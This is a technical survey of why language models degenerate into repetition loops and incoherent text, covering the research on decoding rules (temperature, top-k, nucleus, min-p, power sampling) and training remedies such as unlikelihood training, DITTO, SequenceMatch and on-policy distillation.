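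Training data and circuits are also linked. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) cites evidence that how often word pairs repeat in the training text determines whether induction heads form.

But data cannot be the only influence. Vera Zúñiga gave 17 models random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the latest two. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are transformers of similar size trained on the same collection of text, but Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token from 43% of the starting pairs and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. This small observational check did not control for other differences between the models. It is also weak evidence about ordinary writing, because adding nine tokens of preceding text can change the result completely.

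### Repetition when the facts run out

Copying explains how a loop keeps going but not why it starts, since most text contains something to copy and still doesn't loop. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose in *From Loops to Oops* that a model falls back on repetition when it is uncertain how to continue. They asked for lists of 25 items when far fewer existed. One prompt begins a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. Across 95 such prompts, the base model Pythia-12B usually gave correct answers first, then made some up, and finally repeated itself.

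The same order appeared across models. Small models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger models invented new ones. An early training checkpoint of Pythia mostly repeated itself, and later checkpoints invented more. For questions about people who don't exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger models. Instruction-tuned models also generally repeated less and invented more.

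The order of answers within a list depends partly on how Ivgi and colleagues label them. An item counts as a repetition only if it has already appeared, so repetitions are bound to come late. The labeling doesn't explain why correct answers come before invented ones, or why larger models invent more. However, the researchers created uncertainty by choosing certain questions and did not measure it inside the model.

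In their experiments, raising the temperature reduced repetition in Pythia-12B, but it produced more false answers and fewer correct ones. Counting loops is therefore not enough to judge coherence training. A model that stops looping may have learned something, or it may have started making errors that are harder to notice. A list of invented facts stays on topic and reads well, so it would pass most tests of coherence even if the model had become less truthful.

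### Reasoning models loop too

Looping became less common as developers trained base models into assistants, but it returned in reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, with 20 responses for each combination of problem, model and temperature. A response counted as looping if any 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times.

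The threshold is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition as looping. Loosening it to 10 tokens occurring 10 times raised the share of one model's responses classified as looping from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model needed repeatedly.

All nine models looped under greedy decoding (temperature 0):

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
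|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained by distillation on the written reasoning of QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. If it had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

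Problem difficulty also affected how often models looped. Each model's 20 hardest and 20 easiest problems were selected by how often it solved them at a temperature of 0.8. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it, which happens more often on problems they can solve.

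Responses to the same problem at temperature 0 are often nearly identical, so these percentages are based on about 60 problems, not 1,200 independent trials. But the gaps between small and large models, and between students and teacher, also appeared on a set of 198 difficult science questions.

### When the right step is hard to learn

In one looping response, OpenThinker3-1.5B was working on a problem that pairs up 12 letters to form two-letter words and asks about the last word in alphabetical order. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off where the final loop began and had both models continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful new insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

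Their Proposition 3.1 explains how a student can come to prefer restating a fact over making progress. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation the teacher takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability $p$. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Call these $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the hard ones. Its average training loss is

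$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. Under that condition the loss is lowest when each $q$ equals the weight in front of its logarithm:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.70 and the easy step with probability 0.30. The student also gives the easy step 0.30, but it must divide the remaining 0.70 among five candidates, which leaves 0.14 for each. Under greedy decoding, the teacher makes progress every time, but the student picks the easy step, and picks it again if that step leads back to the same situation.

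A little confusion is enough to cause this. With two candidates, the correct step gets 0.35 and still wins, but with three it gets 0.23 and loses. These probabilities also give the student the lowest possible training loss.

Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a small transformer on walks through a simple network of paths. Each walk goes from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. At each step, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right branch is hard to learn, while jumping back is easy. With greedy decoding, the model often bounced between the start and the junction and reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to choose correctly and the loops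 disappeared.

### Making the same mistake every time

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several more times. Pipis and colleagues call such errors temporally correlated, meaning that the model tends to make the same kind of error whenever it returns to a similar point.

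They reproduced this by changing the example walks so that they chose among the five branches at the junction with equal probability and returned to the start after a dead end. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.20. The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, which would hardly matter if the errors changed from one visit to the next. But the model gave the same branch the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same dead end. The model reached the goal 44% of the time.

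The bias must come at least partly from what the model learned in training, not only from copying its own earlier choice. The model's second-ranked choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selected it, so there was no earlier selection to copy.

Copying can still make such loops worse. In the experiment with the hard choice, the probability of jumping back to the start stayed about the same however often the model returned to the junction. But when one in a thousand training examples was an endless loop, that probability climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. So a few repetitive documents may be enough to teach a model to reinforce its own loops, at least in a simple task.

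### What temperature hides

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature, which removes most loops. In the worked example, however, the student's underlying error is that it gives the correct step a probability of 14% instead of 70%. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, but it can't favor the correct step over the other four hard steps because the student gives all five the same probability. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lifts the correct step's probability from 14% to about 15%, and no temperature can lift it above one in six.

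The student does escape, because sampling sometimes picks another step. But if every wrong choice leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average to find the correct step, while the teacher needs between one and two.

The path experiments show the same difference. Pipis and colleagues trained one model on walks that included the hard choice and occasionally explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, its walks averaged 67 steps, versus 25 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal 72% of the time. With correlated errors, the faults were small and temperature almost eliminated them, so the model reached the goal about 99% of the time and took no more steps than its teacher. In the AIME tests, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, which suggests that some of their faults are of the larger kind.

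### Which explanations compete?

The explanations based on training data, copying circuits and self-reinforcement are compatible. Models learn to copy because human text contains repetition, induction heads and related neurons do the copying, and each repeat makes another more likely. High inflow competes with repetition in the data as the root cause, but the experiment with merged word pairs gave evidence against high inflow.

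Uncertainty and hard-to-learn steps mainly explain how a loop starts. Ivgi and colleagues observed that models repeat themselves when they run out of facts, and Proposition 3.1 shows one way this could happen. When a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations, even a moderately likely repeat can be the most likely one. Copying then keeps the loop going. Correlated errors can also start a loop, and a single looping response may not reveal which of these causes started it.

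Researchers disagree about whether better training can solve the problem. Holtzman and colleagues doubted it, because they blamed repetition on the search for the most probable text. But QwQ-32B rarely loops when solving mathematics problems, even with greedy decoding. For open-ended writing, increasing model size alone has not been enough. Li and colleagues found that repetition fell as base models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but fell only slightly after that, and a model with 66 billion still repeated itself a great deal.

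Post-training does not always prevent repetition, because its effect depends on what the examples contain. Phi-4 rarely looped as an ordinary assistant, but after it was trained on another model's reasoning, 43% of its responses looped. Pipis and colleagues suggest that such reasoning is full of restating and backtracking, which are easy steps for the student model to fall back on. A further round of light reinforcement learning left the rate about the same, at 45%. Developers may therefore need to repeat coherence training, or at least check that the model is still coherent, after each later stage.

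## Why does more random sampling produce incoherent text, and how far can sampling rules repair it?

Greedy decoding makes models loop. Sampling at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens at random in proportion to their probability, removes nearly all the repetition, but the text tends to wander and can end in gibberish. Developers have tried to fix this by changing the sampling rule while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Such changes fix some kinds of incoherence, but they can also alter the opinions a model expresses.

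### Many unlikely tokens add up

A model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and usually only a small fraction of them make sense. Holtzman and colleagues called the rest the unreliable tail. Each token in the tail has a tiny probability, but together they get more probability than they should.

Suppose bad tokens hold 2% of the probability at each step. By the formula in LeCun's argument, only about 2% of 200-token outputs avoid them all, since $0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$. If bad tokens held 0.1% of the probability, about 82% of outputs would avoid them. Models often recover from small errors, so a single bad token need not ruin a text. It does more damage when it makes the model less certain about what comes next, because more of the probability then falls on bad tokens.

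### Uncertainty grows as the model writes

Entropy measures this uncertainty. For the token at step $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and $e^{H_t}$ can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared this figure with perplexity, which is on the same scale. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but in its own long outputs the effective number of choices rose to 61.2.

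*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether larger models avoid the problem. The researchers gave base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters the openings of Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs, and had them continue each one for up to 1,024 tokens. A well-calibrated model would be as uncertain about its own text as it is about human text. These models' uncertainty, measured as entropy, rose as they wrote, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

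For articles and stories, model size made little difference. The gap between entropy and loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the gap.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of rare tokens. Suppose a model derails whenever it writes a token it saw only once among $m$ training tokens. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the risk of derailing at each step is proportional to

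$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

In their code dataset, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, and a thousand times more data would cut the risk to a tenth. In the two text datasets, $\alpha$ was close to 1. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the same increase would only cut the risk to about half, because new rare words keep appearing in human prose. The researchers acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but the results give little reason to expect that scale alone will make unrestricted sampling safe for prose.

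### New subjects, new documents, new speakers

Cao and colleagues also print excerpts from Wikipedia articles as continued by Qwen2.5-14B, a base model. One high-entropy excerpt goes from drink flavors to lemons in a garden, then to magazines and Nashville. Another is a string of symbols and broken web code. The medium-entropy excerpts read like ordinary encyclopedia prose.

A low-entropy excerpt contains the title and opening of an article about an episode of *The Office*, apparently because the model had finished one article and begun another. This is a reasonable prediction for a model trained on one document after another. *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) therefore warns that a change of topic across a document boundary is not automatically a failure. It is still a failure if the user asked for one essay.

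Changes of speaker, such as GPT-3's string of story assignments, have a similar cause, since this kind of list of exercises also appears in training text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that Qwen3-4B-Base often began its response to a mathematics problem by continuing the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

### Three ways to cut off the tail

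Truncation rules discard some of the tokens at each step, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw from those:

- Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches $p$, and discards the rest.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

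Suppose a model has written "The cat slept on the" and gives six possible next tokens the probabilities in the second column. With the settings below, min-p discards tokens with a probability under 4%, which is a tenth of the 40% for "floor", the most likely token.

| Next token | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | 40% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 61% |
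| sofa | 25% | 31% | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| bed | 15% | 19% | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| roof | 10% | 0 | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| moon | 7% | 0 | 0 | 7% | 2% |
| of | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

Lowering the temperature makes the ungrammatical "of" rarer but never rules it out. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, even though the number of sensible ones varies. If one token had a probability of 95% and five others 1% each, top-k would still keep two of the unlikely ones, while nucleus sampling and min-p would keep only the first. If a thousand names were equally likely, top-k would keep three of them, nucleus sampling 900 and min-p all of them.

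*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and reported better quality and diversity than nucleus sampling, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) critically analyzes the method. The choice among these rules is still partly a matter of taste.

Truncation also has theoretical support. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has some chance of occurring in real text.

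### The cost in variety

A threshold also removes legitimate tokens, and this loss compounds over the length of a text, as does the risk of sampling a bad token from the tail. If a rule discards 1% of what people would write at each step, the model can still produce only about 13% of human texts 200 tokens long.

Cao and colleagues test this by measuring how well the adjusted model predicts human text. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 reduced entropy but made the predictions worse. Instruction tuning generally did the same. Llama 3 was an exception, which the researchers suspect was due to a technical fault. So part of the coherence that post-training provides may come from the same tradeoff, in which the text becomes more stable but the model produces fewer unusual continuations.

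Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could, in principle, calibrate a model's entropy without worsening its predictions. It would make a token less likely if that token tends to lead to uncertain text later. But their version would need a separate predictor for every token at every position, so it can't be used in practice.

### Sharpening whole texts

Braverman and colleagues had already described another ideal solution, which is to raise the probability of each complete text to a power. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found a way to approximate this and used it to improve reasoning. Their target is

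$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

where $x$ is a complete response and the sum runs over all possible responses. With $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ sharpens each token choice separately, without regard to what follows, so it is not equivalent. For example, a model asked whether a city should close its center to cars might begin with "No" 40% of the time and always continue with the same stock sentence. The other 60% of the time, it might begin with "Yes" and give one of three equally likely reasons, so each complete "Yes" response has a probability of 20%.

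With $\alpha = 2$, temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities, giving $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for "Yes" and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for "No". Sharpening whole responses squares the probability of each response, then adds the squares for responses with the same first token, giving $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ for "Yes" and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for "No".

| | Share of "Yes" at $\alpha = 2$ | Share of "Yes" at $\alpha = 4$ |
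|---|---|---|
| Temperature $1/\alpha$ | 69% | 84% |
| Sharpened whole responses | 43% | 16% |

The two methods move the answer in opposite directions. Karan and Du argue that looking ahead this way helps with reasoning because it avoids steps that seem promising but lead only to improbable continuations.

Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and replaces the old text $x$ with the new text $x'$ with probability

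$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block. On math problems, this used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

### Does it match reinforcement learning?

Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which they had applied to mathematics problems. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers was:

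| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Low temperature | 63% | 52% | 30% |
| Power sampling | 71% | 62% | 32% |
| GRPO | 74% | 56% | 35% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. But a low temperature alone produced 13 of the 21 percentage points that power sampling gained on mathematics.

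Later studies suggest the result is less general. Zhang and colleagues used 120 problems from the AIME contest, much harder than those in MATH500. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10% to 19%, while power sampling did not consistently improve it. Power sampling also raised the share of responses ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

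They then generated text with the base model but substituted the reinforcement-learned model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed 4% of tokens and recovered about 90% of the improvement. Substituting the base model's own first choice at such points, after the same opening word, recovered only about half. Sharpening can make the base model pick its most likely tokens more often, but on hard problems some of those tokens are wrong.

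*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) questions whether power sampling reaches its target distribution. It found that practical versions mostly search for probable text. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, a simpler method that repeatedly kept the four most probable of 16 partial answers and copied them scored 70.0%. *Power-SMC* (2026), a version of power sampling that is 7 to 40 times faster than the original, scored 70.6%.

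When Talwar and colleagues trained the base model to match the sharpened distribution more closely, its responses became far too short. Every added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so raising probabilities to a power favors short texts. The approximate samplers avoid this only because they don't sample accurately from the sharpened distribution.

### Which failures sampling can repair

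Without any change to the weights, sampling can prevent most loops in ordinary prose, and truncation removes much of the gibberish. Sampling rules are less effective at keeping text on topic. *Sentence Semantic Regression for Text Generation* (2021) found that a GPT-2 model trained to write story endings drifted further from the story as $k$ increased, so a stricter cutoff helps. But *Projected Autoregression* (2026) found high topic drift under every method it tested, in samples of just over 100 tokens.

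Sampling rules help least with keeping to one speaker and stopping in the right place, because they only reweight continuations that already have some probability under the model. If a base model's most likely continuation of a question is more questions, sharpening makes that continuation even more likely. A better prompt can change the model's probabilities, but a sampling rule doesn't take into account that the user wanted an answer. On sustained tasks, sharpening helps with problems the model can often solve already, and much less with harder ones.

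### Sampling rules change opinions too

In the example about cars, the share of "Yes" answers ranged from 16% to 84% without any retraining. When a stance depends on a single token, lowering the temperature always makes the majority answer more frequent. Truncation can remove the minority answer altogether. If the split were 92% to 8%, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would never produce the minority answer.

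Sharpening whole texts also usually favors the dominant opinion, but it can favor a minority opinion when the majority opinion is spread over many wordings. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports the same problem in reasoning tasks. Power sampling made majority votes over several responses to each problem worse in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points. One cause was that a single very probable wrong response could outweigh several differently worded correct ones.

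Temperature can have a large effect on finished assistants. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran seven models through an insider-trading scenario at temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 samples at each setting. Changing the temperature moved one model's result by up to 48 percentage points, while repeated runs at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 points.

Temperature has little effect on other measures. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compared 15 countries, and its rankings stayed nearly identical at every temperature from 0 to 1. These results are compatible because temperature can change how often a model gives its preferred answer without changing which answer it prefers.

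Raising the temperature doesn't reliably restore the variety of human opinion either. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), average agreement with people's choices stayed almost unchanged, at 0.54, when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7. More randomness can also look like political moderation. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that random answers to the 62-proposition Political Compass Test average out at the center.

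A comparison of values before and after training therefore needs to use the same sampling rule for both models. OpenAI's samples from GPT-3 and InstructGPT would not qualify, because they were drawn at different temperatures. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid the problem by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model, as Debevc and colleagues do. Open-ended answers have to be sampled, and even identical settings may not be enough, because a base model can still produce incoherent text at a temperature that keeps an assistant coherent.

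## How little training is enough to stop degeneration?

Training can correct the faulty probabilities that sampling rules work around in a base model. Removing most repetition loops takes little training. Researchers have done it with 1,500 extra updates, a few thousand pairs of outputs and, in one small test, 200 examples. Keeping a model on topic and teaching it to stop have proved harder, and some of these methods made the model worse at one or the other.

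Training's effect on a model's values depends on the content of the training signal as well as the amount. A penalty on repeated words favors no opinion, but most methods also use human text, another model's outputs or a choice between answers, any of which can reflect opinions.

### Penalizing repeated words

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty to the usual loss. For the token at step $t$, unlikelihood training minimizes

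$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a token in $C_t$ is 0.69 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01.

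This version trains on human text, so it never penalizes the loops that the model itself writes. In a second version, the model continues 50-word openings with 100 words of greedy output, and the loss penalizes each word that belongs to a phrase the model has already used.

Welleck and colleagues first trained a transformer on Wikipedia for up to 150,000 updates. They then gave it 1,500 more, about half of which penalized its own text. These are the results with greedy decoding:

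| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on human text | 28% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 14% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 6% | 26.7 |
| (Human text) | 0.6% | |

The penalty on the model's own text cut GPT-2's repetition from 51% to 4%. About a hundredth of the original number of updates can be enough if the only goal is to stop loops.

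But removing loops doesn't guarantee that the text stays on topic. Xu and colleagues, who measured the self-reinforcement of repeated sentences, reran the version with both penalties and found that it repeated little, but its continuations usually had little to do with the opening. The loss may explain this, because lowering the probability of one token must raise that of others. Welleck and colleagues show that with $\alpha = 1$, once a repeated token has a probability above 0.5, an update pushes up every other token in the vocabulary, relevant or not. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticizes the version for human text on the same grounds. Crowdworkers nevertheless preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search.

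### Making each repeat less likely

Xu and colleagues aimed their own method, DITTO, at self-reinforcement. They picked a random sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to find each copy less likely than the last. For token $l$ of copy $n$, the loss is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - \left|\,p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p_{n-1,l}\,\right|\bigr)$$

where $p_{n,l}$ is the token's probability in that copy and $p_{n-1,l}$ its probability in the copy before. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the probability halves each time, for example from 40% to 20% to 10%. This reverses the pattern that keeps a loop going.

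After 10,000 steps, split equally between the DITTO loss and ordinary training on Wikipedia, repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 22% and repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. The model also predicted human text slightly better, with perplexity falling from 25.7 to 24.3. Human judges preferred the DITTO model to the one trained with both unlikelihood penalties in 65% of comparisons, even though the DITTO model repeated itself about three times as often. A low repetition rate alone is therefore a poor measure of coherence.

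Li and colleagues argue that such remedies all work because they penalize repetition in the training data. If so, the penalty that stops degeneration has nothing to do with opinions. DITTO, for example, lowers the probability of a repeated sentence whatever its content. But the other half of its training uses human text, which could shift a model's stances if it differed from the text used in pretraining.

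### Teaching a model to delete its mistakes

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, treated degeneration as a case of compounding errors. They gave the model a backspace token, which deletes the previous token. To teach the model to use it, they occasionally inserted a random token followed by a backspace into the training text.

They also replaced the usual loss, which only covers text that people wrote. SequenceMatch tries to minimize

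$$D_{\chi^2}\!\left(\rho_{\text{data}},\ \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_{\text{data}} + \rho_\theta)\right)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{data}}$ describes how often each partial text and next action occur in the human data, and $\rho_\theta$ describes how often they occur when the model writes. $D_{\chi^2}$ measures the distance between two such distributions. Because the loss depends on the model's own texts, it rises when the model writes text that no person would write.

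Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on web pages by training small add-on matrices, the new backspace token and the output layer. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.85, unlikelihood training 0.89 and SequenceMatch 0.91. Adding the backspace token without the new loss scored 0.84, so the improvement must depend on the loss. However, phrase variety stayed at 0.56, so there is no sign that SequenceMatch reduced repetition.

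The backspace was more clearly useful in arithmetic. After training on 5,000 questions, the model received four partial solutions with wrong digits inserted. It deleted the wrong digits in all four and reached the correct answer in three. The training signal again contains no explicit judgment of opinions, but it does make the model's output more like the web pages, including any opinions in them.

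### When a teacher grades the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores each token. This should reduce exposure bias because the student trains on the kind of text it will have to continue. As Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, write it, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{q(o_t \mid s_t)}{p(o_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

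where $q$ is the student, $p$ the teacher, $o_t$ the token the student chose and $s_t$ the text before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the token receives a score of $\log(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.3$, and training makes it less likely. According to Yu and colleagues, the method has become standard for leading open models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

Yu and colleagues found that training a student model to match a teacher on mathematics problems made looping worse. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The teacher is also a language model, so it too becomes more likely to repeat text that has already been repeated. When given the beginning of a student's loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases. Sixteen repeats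 reduced the measured disagreement between student and teacher 63-fold, so the loss was lowest on the most repetitive text.

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found that three student-teacher pairs trained normally at first, then collapsed within about 30 steps. Almost all responses began to hit the length limit, and the share with highly repetitive endings jumped from near zero to between 30% and 60%. After the collapse, repeated tokens received scores four to nine times as high as other tokens, so each update encouraged more repetition. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rising repetition and truncation in larger models as well, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

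A student can also lose the ability to end its responses. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a mismatch in ending tokens. Base models usually end a document with one token, while assistants end their turn with another. When the student produces its own ending token, the teacher gives that token a low probability, and training suppresses it. The student almost never samples the teacher's token, to which Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave a probability of about $10^{-11}$, so it doesn't learn to use that token instead. Over the run, the probability of the student's own ending token fell from about 0.8 to near zero. Many responses contained the right answer early on but continued until they reached the length limit.

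Telling the generation software to accept either ending token made almost no difference. Adding up the probabilities of all the ending tokens in the training signal, and treating them as a single decision to stop, worked for Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. In a test with K2-Horizon, responses still grew longer late in training, so the mismatch is only part of the problem.

Several other repairs keep the student away from its own bad text:

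- Luo and colleagues mix complete reference solutions into each batch and limit how far the student can move from a reference model. This prevented the collapse and raised accuracy by 7.2% on average.
- Yu and colleagues cap the penalty on tokens the teacher rejects and train directly on the teacher's preferred tokens. Average response length fell from 22,395 tokens to 7,294, and accuracy rose from about 7% to 20%.
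- *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a blend of student and teacher writes the training responses. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, it made responses 41% shorter and raised average accuracy by 6.9 points.

On-policy distillation, at least in its plain form, is therefore an unreliable way to stop loops. It is also one of the least value-neutral methods here, because the teacher's probabilities reflect all its training and could pass on values along with coherence.

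### Matching the meaning of human continuations

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train on the model's own text without a teacher's token scores. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, has the model write several short continuations of a passage. A frozen copy of the model turns each continuation into a list of numbers, called features, that partly captures its meaning. Training then brings the average features of the model's continuations closer to those of the real one:

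$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}[\phi(c,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\phi(c,y)]\,\right\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the passage, $\hat y$ is a continuation by the model, $y$ is a real one, and $\phi$ is the frozen copy. In practice, training rewards each continuation for resembling the real one and penalizes it for resembling the model's other attempts, which makes the model less likely to write the same thing every time.

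The researchers applied energy-based fine-tuning to 100,000 programming questions with solutions, 40,000 samples of plain code and 100,000 pairs of translated sentences, going through each set twice. The training continuations were only eight tokens long, but the gains in matching features persisted and grew in longer outputs. On the programming questions, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and greedy decoding, energy-based fine-tuning solved 55% of test problems, compared with 48% for supervised fine-tuning and 54% for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the model's loss on reference solutions from 0.34 to 0.77, while energy-based fine-tuning reduced it to 0.21.

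The clearest evidence about coherence comes from sample translations. After reinforcement learning, the model sometimes translated a sentence, then drifted into listing versions in other languages and broke off mid-word. Energy-based fine-tuning produced single clean sentences. But the main measurements cover accuracy and fit to reference text, not how well the method prevents loops. Values could also enter through the reference text. Code and translations contain few opinions, but if the references were essays, the model would learn to match their positions as well as their structure.

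### Repairing the point where a loop begins

Pruning removes parts of a trained network so that it needs fewer resources to run, and it often makes looping worse. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model looped in 27% of its greedy outputs before pruning and 63% after pruning and further fine-tuning.

A very small change can prevent a loop. When the researchers replaced just two tokens at the start of each loop in the unpruned model's output, choosing from its two most likely candidates, the share of looping outputs fell from 27% to 11%. They explain why with a bound:

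$$P(\text{degenerate output}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\,\ell}$$

$R$ is the probability of entering a loop, $\rho$ is the highest probability of staying in it for another step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps that make an output count as degenerate. If $\ell$ is 30, lowering $\rho$ from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts $\rho^{\ell}$ from 21% to 4%. Modestly raising the chance of escape at each step can therefore prevent most long loops.

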